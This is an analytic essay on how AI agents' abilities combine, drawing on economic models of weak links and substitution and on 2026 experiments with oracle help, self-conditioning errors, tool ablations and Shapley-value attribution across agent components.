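The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose one ability stays at a level of 1 while the other improves from 1 to 4, and then without limit:

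| Elasticity σ | Rule for combining | Output with the other ability at 4 | Output with the other ability unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | The weaker ability sets the output | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | Geometric mean, a form of product | 2 | Unlimited |
| Infinite | Ordinary average | 2.5 | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, the neglected ability caps output. When σ is above 1, enough strength in one ability can make up for any shortage in the other, and this also holds when σ is exactly 1 unless the other ability is completely absent. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* uses both low and high values of σ in a model of national economies. A problem anywhere in the production chain can reduce output substantially when inputs are complementary, while output depends disproportionately on the most productive producers when goods are highly substitutable.

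Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* models AI research as limited by its weakest link. In this model, useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, raw inputs or the technology for dividing, coordinating and integrating the work. When that technology is scarcer, adding more AI researchers doesn't increase useful effort. According to the article, a shortage of raw inputs has usually mattered more in the past.

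Adding hazards corresponds to a σ of 1/2. If planning were the invented agent's only source of failure, its horizon would be 17.3 hours. The figure would be 23.1 hours for memory alone, 34.7 for perception and 69.3 for learning. The agent's actual horizon is 6.9 hours, the reciprocal of the sum of these four figures' reciprocals. This is the harmonic rule without the averaging.

When performance is measured by success rate, the same agent follows the product rule, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. An elasticity estimated on one scale therefore cannot be applied to another. Even when σ is 1, perfecting one ability has a limited effect because no probability can exceed 1.

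### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a CES function with σ below 1 to study automation. They call the tasks "weak links", because unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of total costs, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

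At a σ of 1/2, this is Amdahl's limit. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so perfecting it would raise GDP by about 2%. Perfecting cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would raise it by 50%. At their preferred σ of 0.3, perfecting the same cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, while at a σ of 3/4 it would more than triple GDP.

The invented agent's maximum gain from perfect planning depends heavily on σ. With planning at 40% of the total, the same formula gives a maximum multiple of 1.24 when σ is 0.3, 1.67 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They also note that the share of income paid for computers fell from 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes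 Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. These facts support weak links across an economy, but they don't show what σ is for planning and memory inside an agent.

Jones and Tonetti find that automation has historically raised productivity mainly by spreading to more tasks. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. However, the results are sensitive to the dates at which tasks became automated, which they got from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but halving the assumed pace of automation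 cuts that minimum to 0.1 points.

Their model also makes the last few weak links very important. With a σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the other 5%. In a simulation that continues historical patterns, growth accelerates so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the existing trend. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. The invented agent's horizon grows in a similar way, gaining two-thirds of its final 69 hours only with the third fix.

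### Fixing one task changes the others

These calculations hold everything else fixed when one task improves. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take greater care over strategy.

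In a hypothetical example, a worker splits the day equally among four tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A machine then takes over one task at the same quality, one quarter. The worker now gives each remaining task a third of the day, and output rises to 2.4 times its original level. A second machine of the same quality multiplies output by another 1.7. A third adds nothing, because the quality of the last task doubles while the quality of the task handed over halves, from one half to one quarter.

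Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the return to automating one task depends on which others a firm has automated, so firms may need to adopt several tools together. They argue that indices that add up the automation risk of separate tasks will overstate how many workers machines displace. The same mechanism could benefit an agent with a limited token budget. If the harness took over record-keeping, the model would have more tokens to spend on planning, so a memory fix would also reduce planning errors.

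*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models another link between steps. An AI system can carry out several consecutive steps before a person checks the final output, and it repeats the whole chain until the output passes. In one example, the AI system succeeds at three steps with probabilities of 95%, 30% and 90%. Considered alone, the middle step would take less time if a person did it. But the whole chain succeeds 26% of the time and each check takes 4 units of time, so the expected total is 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each step is assigned separately to whichever of the two takes less time. Automating the unreliable middle step saves time overall because the AI system then doesn't have to stop between the first and third steps.

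Data on AI use fit this account. Demirer and colleagues found that AI-executed steps cluster together in workflows more than they would by chance, and that among similar steps, AI is more likely to execute those whose neighbours it also executes. A language model supplied the order of tasks for one of their two datasets, but practitioners documented the order for the other. The evidence is observational, so the clustering could also arise because neighbouring steps share some unmeasured feature that makes them suitable for AI.

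### When one ability covers for another

The product rule does not hold in Kremer's example of a second pilot who can take over if the first one fails. If each pilot fails independently 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time. The better the first pilot is, the less the backup matters, so the two are substitutes. Similarly, an agent that can reread a file whenever it needs to can manage with a poorer memory of its contents.

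Overlap between abilities changes how much a single fix appears to help. If a perfect planner also prevented two-thirds of the invented agent's memory failures, by writing down in advance what later steps will need, fixing planning would appear to help more. If half of the agent's planning failures needed both fixes, because it must first make a good plan and then remember it, fixing planning alone would appear to help less.

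| Relationship between the failures | Perfect planning alone | Perfect memory alone | Both | Both, if the separate multiples simply multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11.6 hours | 9.9 hours | 23.1 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Planning covers for memory | 17.3 hours | 9.9 hours | 23.1 hours | 24.8 hours |
| Planning needs memory | 8.7 hours | 9.9 hours | 23.1 hours | 12.4 hours |

The agent with both fixes is the same in every row, but fixing planning alone appears to add anywhere from less than 2 hours to more than 10. In the last row, memory looks like the bottleneck. Testing planning and memory separately would not show how far the agent could go with both. If planning can replace some memory but nothing can replace perception, the standard CES function could not describe the pattern either, because it gives every pair of inputs the same elasticity of substitution, σ.

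Tasks may also differ in which ability they demand. Suppose half of all tasks can fail only through bad planning and the other half only through lost memory, each at a rate of 0.10 failures per hour. On 6.9-hour tasks, the agent succeeds half the time. Perfecting either ability raises the success rate to 75%, and perfecting both raises it to 100%, so each fix adds 25 points regardless of order. If every task could instead fail in both ways, each at 0.05 failures per hour, the first fix would raise success from 50% to only 71%, and the second would add the remaining 29 points. Data on task length and success alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

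### When one advance improves several abilities

Amdahl's limit applies to a fix that affects only one part of the work, but a more capable underlying model might improve planning, memory use and perception together. Halving only the invented agent's planning failures lengthens its horizon from 6.9 hours to 8.7, while halving all four kinds of failure doubles it to 13.9.

Demirer and colleagues build this kind of general improvement into their model. The chance of success on a step is α^*d*, where α is the quality of the AI system and *d* is the difficulty of the step. The difficulties of the steps in a chain add up, and a higher α improves every step at once. The benefit is uneven because firms change how they divide the work at particular thresholds. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI when α is below 0.5, uses it for only the easy step when α is between 0.5 and about 0.92, and hands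 over both steps above that. Further improvements become more valuable at each threshold. A general advance can therefore seem to achieve little for some time and then make much longer unsupervised runs worthwhile.

The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) makes a similar objection to Jones's forecasts. It argues that AI acquired general-purpose learning about a decade ago, so progress on one task now carries over to others, and many weak links could disappear at roughly the same time. It forecasts annual economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It predicts that there will still be weak links afterwards, such as energy, but that few will depend on human labour. Its main evidence is the growth in METR's time horizons and similar benchmark trends, which it extends to physical work. That extension is the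 least certain step in the argument, because METR's tasks mostly involve software.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Better machines may also make people more productive at the tasks they keep. Both effects would weaken the limit over time without changing the arithmetic at any one moment. If a laboratory could remove 0.03 failures per hour from any one source in the invented agent each year, it would start with planning, raising the horizon from 6.9 to 9.9 hours. Removing all the memory failures in the second year would raise it to 17.3 hours. In the third year, the laboratory could remove only 0.02 failures per hour, because no source would have more than that left.

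## Experiments that hand the agent one missing ability

The easiest way for a laboratory to find an agent's largest source of failure is to read failed runs and count each type of error. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, did this for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On web tasks, 78% of the errors it analysed were failures to locate the right element on the page. In games, 71% were misreadings of the state of play. The paper concludes that failures arise mainly before high-level planning. Gemini itself sorted the errors into categories that people had drawn up, and people checked a sample of 100.

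Counts like these show where runs went wrong, but not how many would have succeeded without the error. Suppose 78 of 100 failed runs contain a perception error, and half of those 78 would still have failed later because of bad planning. Perfect perception would then rescue only 39 runs. An oracle intervention on perception measures that number directly. But the agent still has to read and use the help, so a small gain could mean either that the ability hardly mattered or that the agent used the help poorly.

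### Three games and three kinds of help

Rakhsha and colleagues built three small game worlds for their LUMINA experiments:

- In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list, one position at a time, until it matches a shorter target list. Each deletion shifts the later items down by one. The agent must work from left to right, so it cannot recover from a wrong deletion.
- In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching tree for a particular value. It sees only the nodes it has asked about, so it has to remember which ones it has yet to explore.
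- In GridWorld, the agent crosses a fully visible grid within a limited number of moves. Stepping into a hole costs three extra moves.

The planning oracle adds a hint about the next step, such as which square to reach first. The state-tracking oracle adds an exact summary of the current situation, such as the agent's position or the nodes it has found. The history-pruning oracle deletes all earlier turns and rewrites the task as if it began from the current state. Pruning only makes sense with state tracking, because the agent would otherwise lose its place. This leaves six possible configurations instead of eight. Each oracle does work that the model could in principle have done from its own transcript.

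The main experiments used four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out some reasoning before each action, but their extended thinking mode was off. These are the success rates, averaged over 1,300 to 3,000 tasks per world for Qwen3, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o as a check:

| World and model | No help | Planning | State | Planning + state | State + pruning | All three |
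|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld, 4B | 12% | 12% | 18% | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| ListWorld, 8B | 12% | 15% | 21% | 23% | 35% | 51% |
| ListWorld, 14B | 12% | 14% | 19% | 29% | 62% | 70% |
| ListWorld, 32B | 17% | 19% | 30% | 33% | 53% | 64% |
| ListWorld, GPT-4o | 68% | 28% | 79% | 83% | 62% | 97% |
| TreeWorld, 4B | 24% | 34% | 29% | 37% | 54% | 72% |
| TreeWorld, 8B | 20% | 36% | 25% | 51% | 46% | 58% |
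| TreeWorld, 14B | 63% | 81% | 85% | 96% | 79% | 87% |
| TreeWorld, 32B | 49% | 65% | 93% | 97% | 66% | 82% |
| GridWorld, 4B | 38% | 75% | 43% | 86% | 43% | 81% |
| GridWorld, 8B | 51% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 81% | 69% |
| GridWorld, 14B | 81% | 91% | 66% | 94% | 59% | 71% |
| GridWorld, 32B | 73% | 96% | 88% | 98% | 76% | 81% |

Rakhsha and colleagues report that help with planning improved performance most consistently. Among the Qwen3 models, it raised the success rate in 34 of 36 comparisons, although planning alone added at most 3 points in ListWorld. Help with state tracking raised the success rate in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its average gain was about 12 points, compared with 13 for planning.

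Which oracle helped most depended on the environment. After the researchers adjusted task lengths to even out success rates, pruning helped most in ListWorld and state tracking helped most in TreeWorld. In GridWorld, planning helped, state tracking had little effect and pruning made performance worse. The researchers suggest that an agent navigating a grid benefits from knowing where it has been.

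They also found that pruning helped the 4B and 8B models on average and hurt the two larger ones. In the unadjusted rates, the effect depends heavily on the world. Pruning helped every size of Qwen3 in ListWorld, especially the 14B model, which rose from 19% to 62%. The split by size is clearest in TreeWorld. Google's Gemma 3 models, which the researchers tested only in ListWorld, also gained from pruning at all three sizes, while planning alone did little for them.

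### Reading the combinations

Planning and state tracking were not consistently complements or substitutes. Across the twelve pairings of a Qwen3 model with a world, their additive interaction was positive in six and negative in six. It ranged from −13 to +18 points and averaged close to zero.

Some of the negative values arise because scores cannot exceed 100%. For the 32B model in TreeWorld, adding the separate gains in percentage points predicts 109%. Adding them in log-odds predicts 96%, close to the actual result of 97%. The 12-point shortfall on the additive scale is therefore not evidence that one kind of help substitutes for the other.

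A few interactions hold whatever scale success is measured on, because the effect changes direction. State tracking on its own lowered the 14B model's success in GridWorld from 81% to 66%, but it raised success from 91% to 94% when the model also had planning hints. Planning hints on their own cut GPT-4o's success in ListWorld from 68% to 28%, but they added 4 points when the model also had the state summary. Perhaps a description of the next list confuses a model that has lost track of the current one. Pruning lowered GPT-4o's success by 17 points without planning hints and raised it by 14 with them. Rakhsha and colleagues take the 17-point drop as a further sign that pruning can hurt larger models, but GPT-4o's best result, 97%, came with pruning on.

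In half of the twelve pairings, the agent did worse with all three oracles than with only the planning and state-tracking oracles. The 14B model completed 81% of GridWorld tasks with no oracles and 71% with all three. In the summed-hazard model, removing a source of failure can never do harm. The oracles probably did harm here because each one works by changing the prompt, which affects the model's behavior as well as the information it has. The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on the model following the added instructions accurately.

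### Most steps right, almost no tasks finished

On some of the longest tasks, the models chose a correct action more than 60% of the time but completed almost none of the tasks. The chain model explains most of this, since a step accuracy of 60% gives a success rate of 0.6% on a ten-step task. The gap between step accuracy and task success was widest in ListWorld, where one wrong deletion ruins the task, whereas a wasted query in TreeWorld only uses up a turn.

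ListWorld tasks needed between two and 20 deletions. If steps were independent, the same arithmetic would put the 14B model's step accuracy at about 74% without help, when it completed 12% of tasks, and about 97% with all three oracles, when it completed 70%. The oracles would then have removed nearly nine-tenths of its step errors. The model still failed three tasks in ten, even though it had the current list, the next list to aim for and a short prompt, and only had to name the right position.

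### Supplying both the knowledge and the plan

Sinha and colleagues studied this last ability, execution, by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a series of those words, one named in the prompt on each turn. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because the prompts supplied the rest, it had nothing to decide or recall from training.

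All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that only a larger model might have stored.

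The researchers then tested the parts of the task separately. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. When the models were given the numbers and only had to keep the running total, their accuracy declined slowly, but they still did much better than on the full task. The difficulty came mainly from keeping track of the total while also looking up numbers.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong direction

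Accuracy on each turn also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline had to come from the length of the context, and it almost disappeared for the largest models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But the more errors the history contained, the worse every non-thinking model did, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They explain that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

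Self-conditioning makes step errors depend on each other, whereas the chain model assumes they are independent. Improving accuracy on early steps therefore also reduces later errors, because fewer mistakes enter the context.

Deleting all but the most recent turns reduced the problem. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier turns. Telling the models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

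An agent's error usually also changes something outside the transcript, such as a file or a database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original experiments had no environment for an error to change. It varies the transcript and the environment separately and finds that removing an error from the transcript does harm if its effects remain. An agent that deleted the wrong file, for example, still needs to know that it did. The practical remedy is therefore to repair the damage as well as the transcript.

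Recovering from one error may also help an agent recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the first, and 47.5% when it was of a different type. The difference could be due to learning within the run. But some types of error are easier to fix, and a first error that the agent recovered from is more likely to be one of those, so a later error of the same type would also be easier to fix.

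### Thinking before answering

With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

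Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers looked for the largest batch of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not get past six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 words, and Claude's about one in 2,000. Taking a majority vote over many short answers, with the same number of tokens, helped only slightly, so the benefit seems to come from working through the steps in order.

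Thinking both lengthened execution and removed the self-conditioning, so one advance can evidently improve several things at once. However, the task is narrow, and an agent with a code tool could do the whole sum with a short program. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% to 48% of failures resembled it, depending on the benchmark, but warned that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

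### What a tool does and what it shows

The effect of removing an ability is hard to interpret because a tool often serves two purposes. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions by writing database queries in SQL. The agent knows the data by business terms such as "monthly revenue", and a translator tool converts requests in those terms into SQL. The agent is not allowed to browse the database's catalogue, so the translator's output is also the only place where it sees the real names of tables and columns.

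An ordinary ablation removes the translator, so the agent loses both the translation into SQL and the view of the real table and column names. Khoeurn and colleagues added a third condition, a read-only lookup that gives the real table and column behind each business term but writes no SQL. The difference between the lookup and no tool measures the value of seeing the names, and the difference between the translator and the lookup measures the value of the translation.

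| Setting | With translator | With neither tool | With lookup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite databases | 80.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery databases | 64.8% | 58.2% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with names replaced by codes | 79.0% | 22.2% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery databases | 45.0% | 9.6% | 57.9% |

On BigQuery, removing the translator lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The translator's small net benefit combined a gain of 24.9 points from seeing the names with a loss of 18.3 from using the translator. When the researchers replaced the names in the SQLite databases with meaningless codes, the translator's apparent contribution rose from 3.2 points to 56.8. The translation itself was no more useful than before, but Gemini could no longer guess the names, so it depended on whichever tool displayed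 them.

The lookup beat the translator in all eight settings, significantly in six, partly because the translator was flawed. On BigQuery it could not compile 67 of its 436 predefined measures, and Gemini usually wrote the final query itself. A better translator might have helped. The lookup's advantage is unlikely to come from showing more columns, because the two tools revealed almost the same number on average.

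History pruning in LUMINA has the same ambiguity. It shortens the context, which may help, but it removes the agent's record of where it has been, which may hurt. The experiment measures only the net effect. A version that kept a list of past positions but deleted everything else could separate the two effects.

### Perfect perception

Oracle tests that give agents perfect perception have so far mostly found modest gains. The gains should be much larger if most failures begin with perception, as the error counts in AgentVQA suggest.

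*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most relevant to current models, which uses 870 household tasks in simulated homes. The model decides what to do, and a rule-based program carries out each command in the same way for every model, so failures come from the model's decisions. The model learns the outcome only from images. People completed 95.4% of the tasks, and the best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 42.1%.

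Telling the agents whether their last action had worked, such as whether a tap had closed, raised success by 6.8 to 12.4 points. Telling them the true state of every visible object raised it by at most a third as much. Even the largest gain would close less than a quarter of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and people.

Wei and colleagues also ran the opposite test, replacing all the images with black ones, and no model succeeded on more than 7.4% of tasks. Perception was nearly indispensable, but perfecting part of it helped only moderately. Removing an ability shows whether the agent needs it at all, which can give a very different impression of its importance than using an oracle to measure how much the agent would gain from improving it.

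*PRISM* (2026) reports a somewhat larger effect for GPT-5.2 in another simulated home. The agent succeeded on 74% of tasks with a perfect list of visible objects and on 62% when a vision model made the list, a difference of only five or six tasks out of 45. With 40% of the objects randomly deleted from the perfect list, it succeeded on 64%, slightly more than with the vision model's list. The paper attributes this to systematic errors in the vision model. An agent that misses a cup at random may see it on a second look, but one that never recognises that kind of cup will keep missing it. The random deletions reduced success most on long tasks.

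In other tests, most failures remained after researchers supplied the facts. In *OmniSmartHome* (2026), exact data on where people were, which way they faced and where sounds came from raised the share of correct goals from 47.1% to 51.1%. A method that better organised imperfect evidence reached 54.1% without the exact data. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026) gave a model the true layout of spatial puzzles as text, and the model still solved only 35.2% of them.

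*Omni-Decision* (2026) swapped components rather than perfecting them. In a system that answers questions about video and sound, using a weaker model for planning lowered the score by 23.3 points, and using the same model for perception lowered it by 15.8. Once the planner was weak enough, the quality of perception no longer mattered. Testing a perception oracle with a poor planner would therefore make perception look unimportant.

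### From small models and toy worlds to current agents

The exact gains in LUMINA are a poor guide to current agents. They varied with model size and game, and all the Qwen3 models ran without thinking mode, which made a large difference in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. The planning test is also hard to repeat on real tasks, because they rarely have a single best next step that a program could compute.

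Small models may also have weaknesses that larger ones lack. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, even when the feedback is perfect. Researchers who gave such a model better error messages could wrongly conclude that feedback is unimportant. More capable models can also misuse help. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could simulate the results of an action before taking it, but they hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulations.

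The gap between partial progress and finished tasks carries over to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tested agents on long computer tasks and gave partial credit. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.2% of the available credit, and GPT-5.5 earned 49.5%. But no model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take a person more than about two and a quarter hours. All the agents the paper audited were weak at recovering and tracking information that was not currently visible, the ability that the state-tracking oracle supplied in TreeWorld.

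*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that seeing a problem is different from dealing with it. Its agents managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, came and went. Each week the agent wrote down what it thought was happening and placed an order. Deb and Krishnan scored the agent's costs on a scale set by two reference policies. A policy that ignored all the warning signs scored 0, and one that calculated the probability of each hidden problem from the same observations the agent received scored 1.

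Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Their scores still ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the policy that ignored the signs. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, but they spent more on protection than it was worth. The agents may have fallen short of the better policy partly because it used the simulation's exact probabilities, which they had only in general terms. That advantage can't explain why two of them also did worse than the policy that ignored the signs.

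## Experiments that switch several components on and off

An ablation of an agent with five components normally produces six scores, one for the complete agent and one for each version with a component missing. Five components can be combined in 32 ways, so 26 versions remain untested. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little because the other still does it, so both look useless. Adding components one at a time to a bare model instead makes each of the two look essential. An experimenter has to test the two components both together and separately to find the overlap.

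### What single removals miss

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* tests an agent with all eight combinations of three tools, from none to all three. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.2, translates the statements of 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, without proving them. Compiler feedback lets it compile a draft and read the error messages. Search lets it look up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library or on the web. The third tool, a small specialised model called Herald, supplies a first draft. A translation counts as faithful if it compiles and both AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, find that it means the same as the original.

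| Other tools | Faithful translations without Herald | With Herald |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 24.50% |
| Search | 33.00% | 36.00% |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25% | 58.75% |
| Search and compiler feedback | 62.00% | 60.50% |

Without Herald, search alone adds 13.25 points and compiler feedback alone adds 41.5. Together they add 42.25 points, less than the 54.75 expected if the gains were additive. The resulting 62% is below the lowest prediction from the four rules for combining gains, 68%, so the tools are substitutes under all four.

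Removing search from the full agent lowers its score from 60.50% to 58.75%, a loss of 1.75 points, while adding search to the bare model raises its score by 13.25 points. Both figures are correct measures of search's value for their own starting points. Across all three tools, the losses from removing each one alone sum to 24.75 points and the gains from adding each one alone sum to 59.5, while adding all three together gains 40.75.

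The two tools overlap because both draw on the same installation of Lean, so an agent that misremembers a name can discover the mistake from either a lookup or the compiler's error message. In the 384 cases with complete logs, adding search cut compilations from 1,496 to 1,050. But the agent also made 1,726 lookups, which nearly doubled its total calls to the two tools, and its success rate hardly changed. Jarmak describes this as common in coding agents, where improvements at one layer often don't improve the final outcome.

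Compiler feedback also changed which kinds of failure remained. Without tools, 74% of translations did not compile. With compiler feedback alone, 8.5% did not compile, and another 30% compiled but failed the judges' test of meaning. Looking up names does little to fix this second kind of failure, in which the statement is well formed but expresses the wrong theorem.

The version without tools is a single response from the model, whereas the other seven run in a loop, so looping may account for part of the first gain. The overlap doesn't depend on this difference, because all four versions with Herald run in a loop, and among them adding search and feedback together gains 9.75 points less than the sum of their separate gains.

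Herald's drafts raised success by 3 to 5 percentage points when the agent had no compiler feedback and lowered it by about 2 when it did. The paper suggests that the agent may have stuck too closely to the drafts. However, the losses were only ten and six theorems out of 400, so it is uncertain whether the drafts did any harm.

Removing components one at a time can reveal interactions if the experiment also removes them together. *STACKPLANNER* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two kinds of memory in a system where a coordinator delegates research to other agents. Task memory is a record of the current job, which the coordinator can summarise or prune. Experience memory holds facts and procedures from earlier jobs. The scores, out of 100, measure the word overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones.

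| Benchmark | Full system | Loss without task memory | Loss without experience memory | Sum of the two losses | Loss without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| MuSiQue | 16.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| GAIA | 7.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 9.9 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing both memories reduces performance by more than twice the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The memories are substitutes here because each can compensate for much of the loss of the other, so removing only one at a time understates the importance of both. On MuSiQue and FRAMES, the joint loss is smaller than the sum, so the memories are complements, and each helps more when the other is present. On GAIA, the joint loss is almost equal to the sum.

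Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two memories play complementary roles, but they are complements in the economic sense (each adds more when the other is present) on only two of the four benchmarks. The ablation used Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model from 2024, and its scores are so low that a few different answers could change the pattern on GAIA.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 46.1 with a fixed set of procedures, 48.2 when it could retrieve experience, and 52.5 when its coordinator had also been trained with reinforcement learning. They infer that the full gain requires both retrieval and training, but showing this would require the score of a trained coordinator without retrieval, which the experiment lacks. A score of about 50 would mean that the two gains simply add, while 52.5 would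 mean that retrieval adds nothing once the coordinator is trained.

### What a Shapley value averages away

A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which a developer could add the components, so it does not depend on a choice of starting point. The eight scores for the agent in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* give Shapley values of 32.5 points for compiler feedback, 7.0 for search and 1.2 for Herald. Shapley values always sum to the total gain, which is 40.75 points here (the values above are rounded), so they are a convenient way to divide credit.

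Average effects are less useful for deciding what to build next. Search adds 11.5 or 13.25 points if the agent lacks compiler feedback, and 0.75 or 1.75 if it has it, so no developer would gain the average of 7 points by adding search to this agent.

Nor can Shapley values alone reveal an interaction. Suppose two improvements together raise an agent's success rate from 20% to 60%:

| Success with A alone | Success with B alone | Success with both | Relationship, in percentage points | Shapley values |
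|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 60% | No interaction | 20 and 20 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | Complements | 20 and 20 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Substitutes | 20 and 20 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, so only the scores of the individual combinations show whether an agent needs both improvements or just one.

The largest set of Shapley values for agents comes from ShapleyFlow, a method that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*. Their workflow has separate components for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all initially running on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers switched every possible subset of the components to a second model, which makes 16 versions, and repeated this for nine models on more than 1,500 tasks in seven domains. Upgrading a component shows more directly than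 removing it how much a better ability would help.

These are the Shapley values for upgrades to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four of the domains, in points:

| Domain | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 |
| Robot cooperation | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 | 83.8 |
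| Operating-system tasks | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 59.8 |

The action component accounts for over four-fifths of the gain in theorem proving but about an eighth in operating-system tasks, where reasoning contributes the most. Results with GPT-4 Turbo differ between the tasks in the same way. The workflow's bottleneck therefore depends on the task, even when the model and the workflow's structure stay the same.

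Some of the contrast may come from how the workflow divides tasks between components. The reasoning component recommends a next step, and the action component turns the recommendation into something the environment can execute. A good recommendation for a terminal command may contain nearly the whole answer, whereas the action component still has to do most of the work when it writes a proof.

Yang and colleagues give all 16 scores for Claude on algebra problems. Upgrading planning alone lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, but upgrading it after reasoning and action raised the rate from 69.6% to 78.0%. The drop amounts to only eight problems out of 250, so planning may have had no real effect on its own. Either way, a developer who tested each upgrade separately would have rejected the planning upgrade, even though it added 8.4 points when combined with the other two.

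The scores fit less well with the paper's finding that reasoning and action have the strongest positive synergy in mathematics and theorem proving. On these algebra problems, upgrading both raised the score by about 4 points less than the sum of the gains from upgrading each alone, averaged over the four possible states of the other two components.

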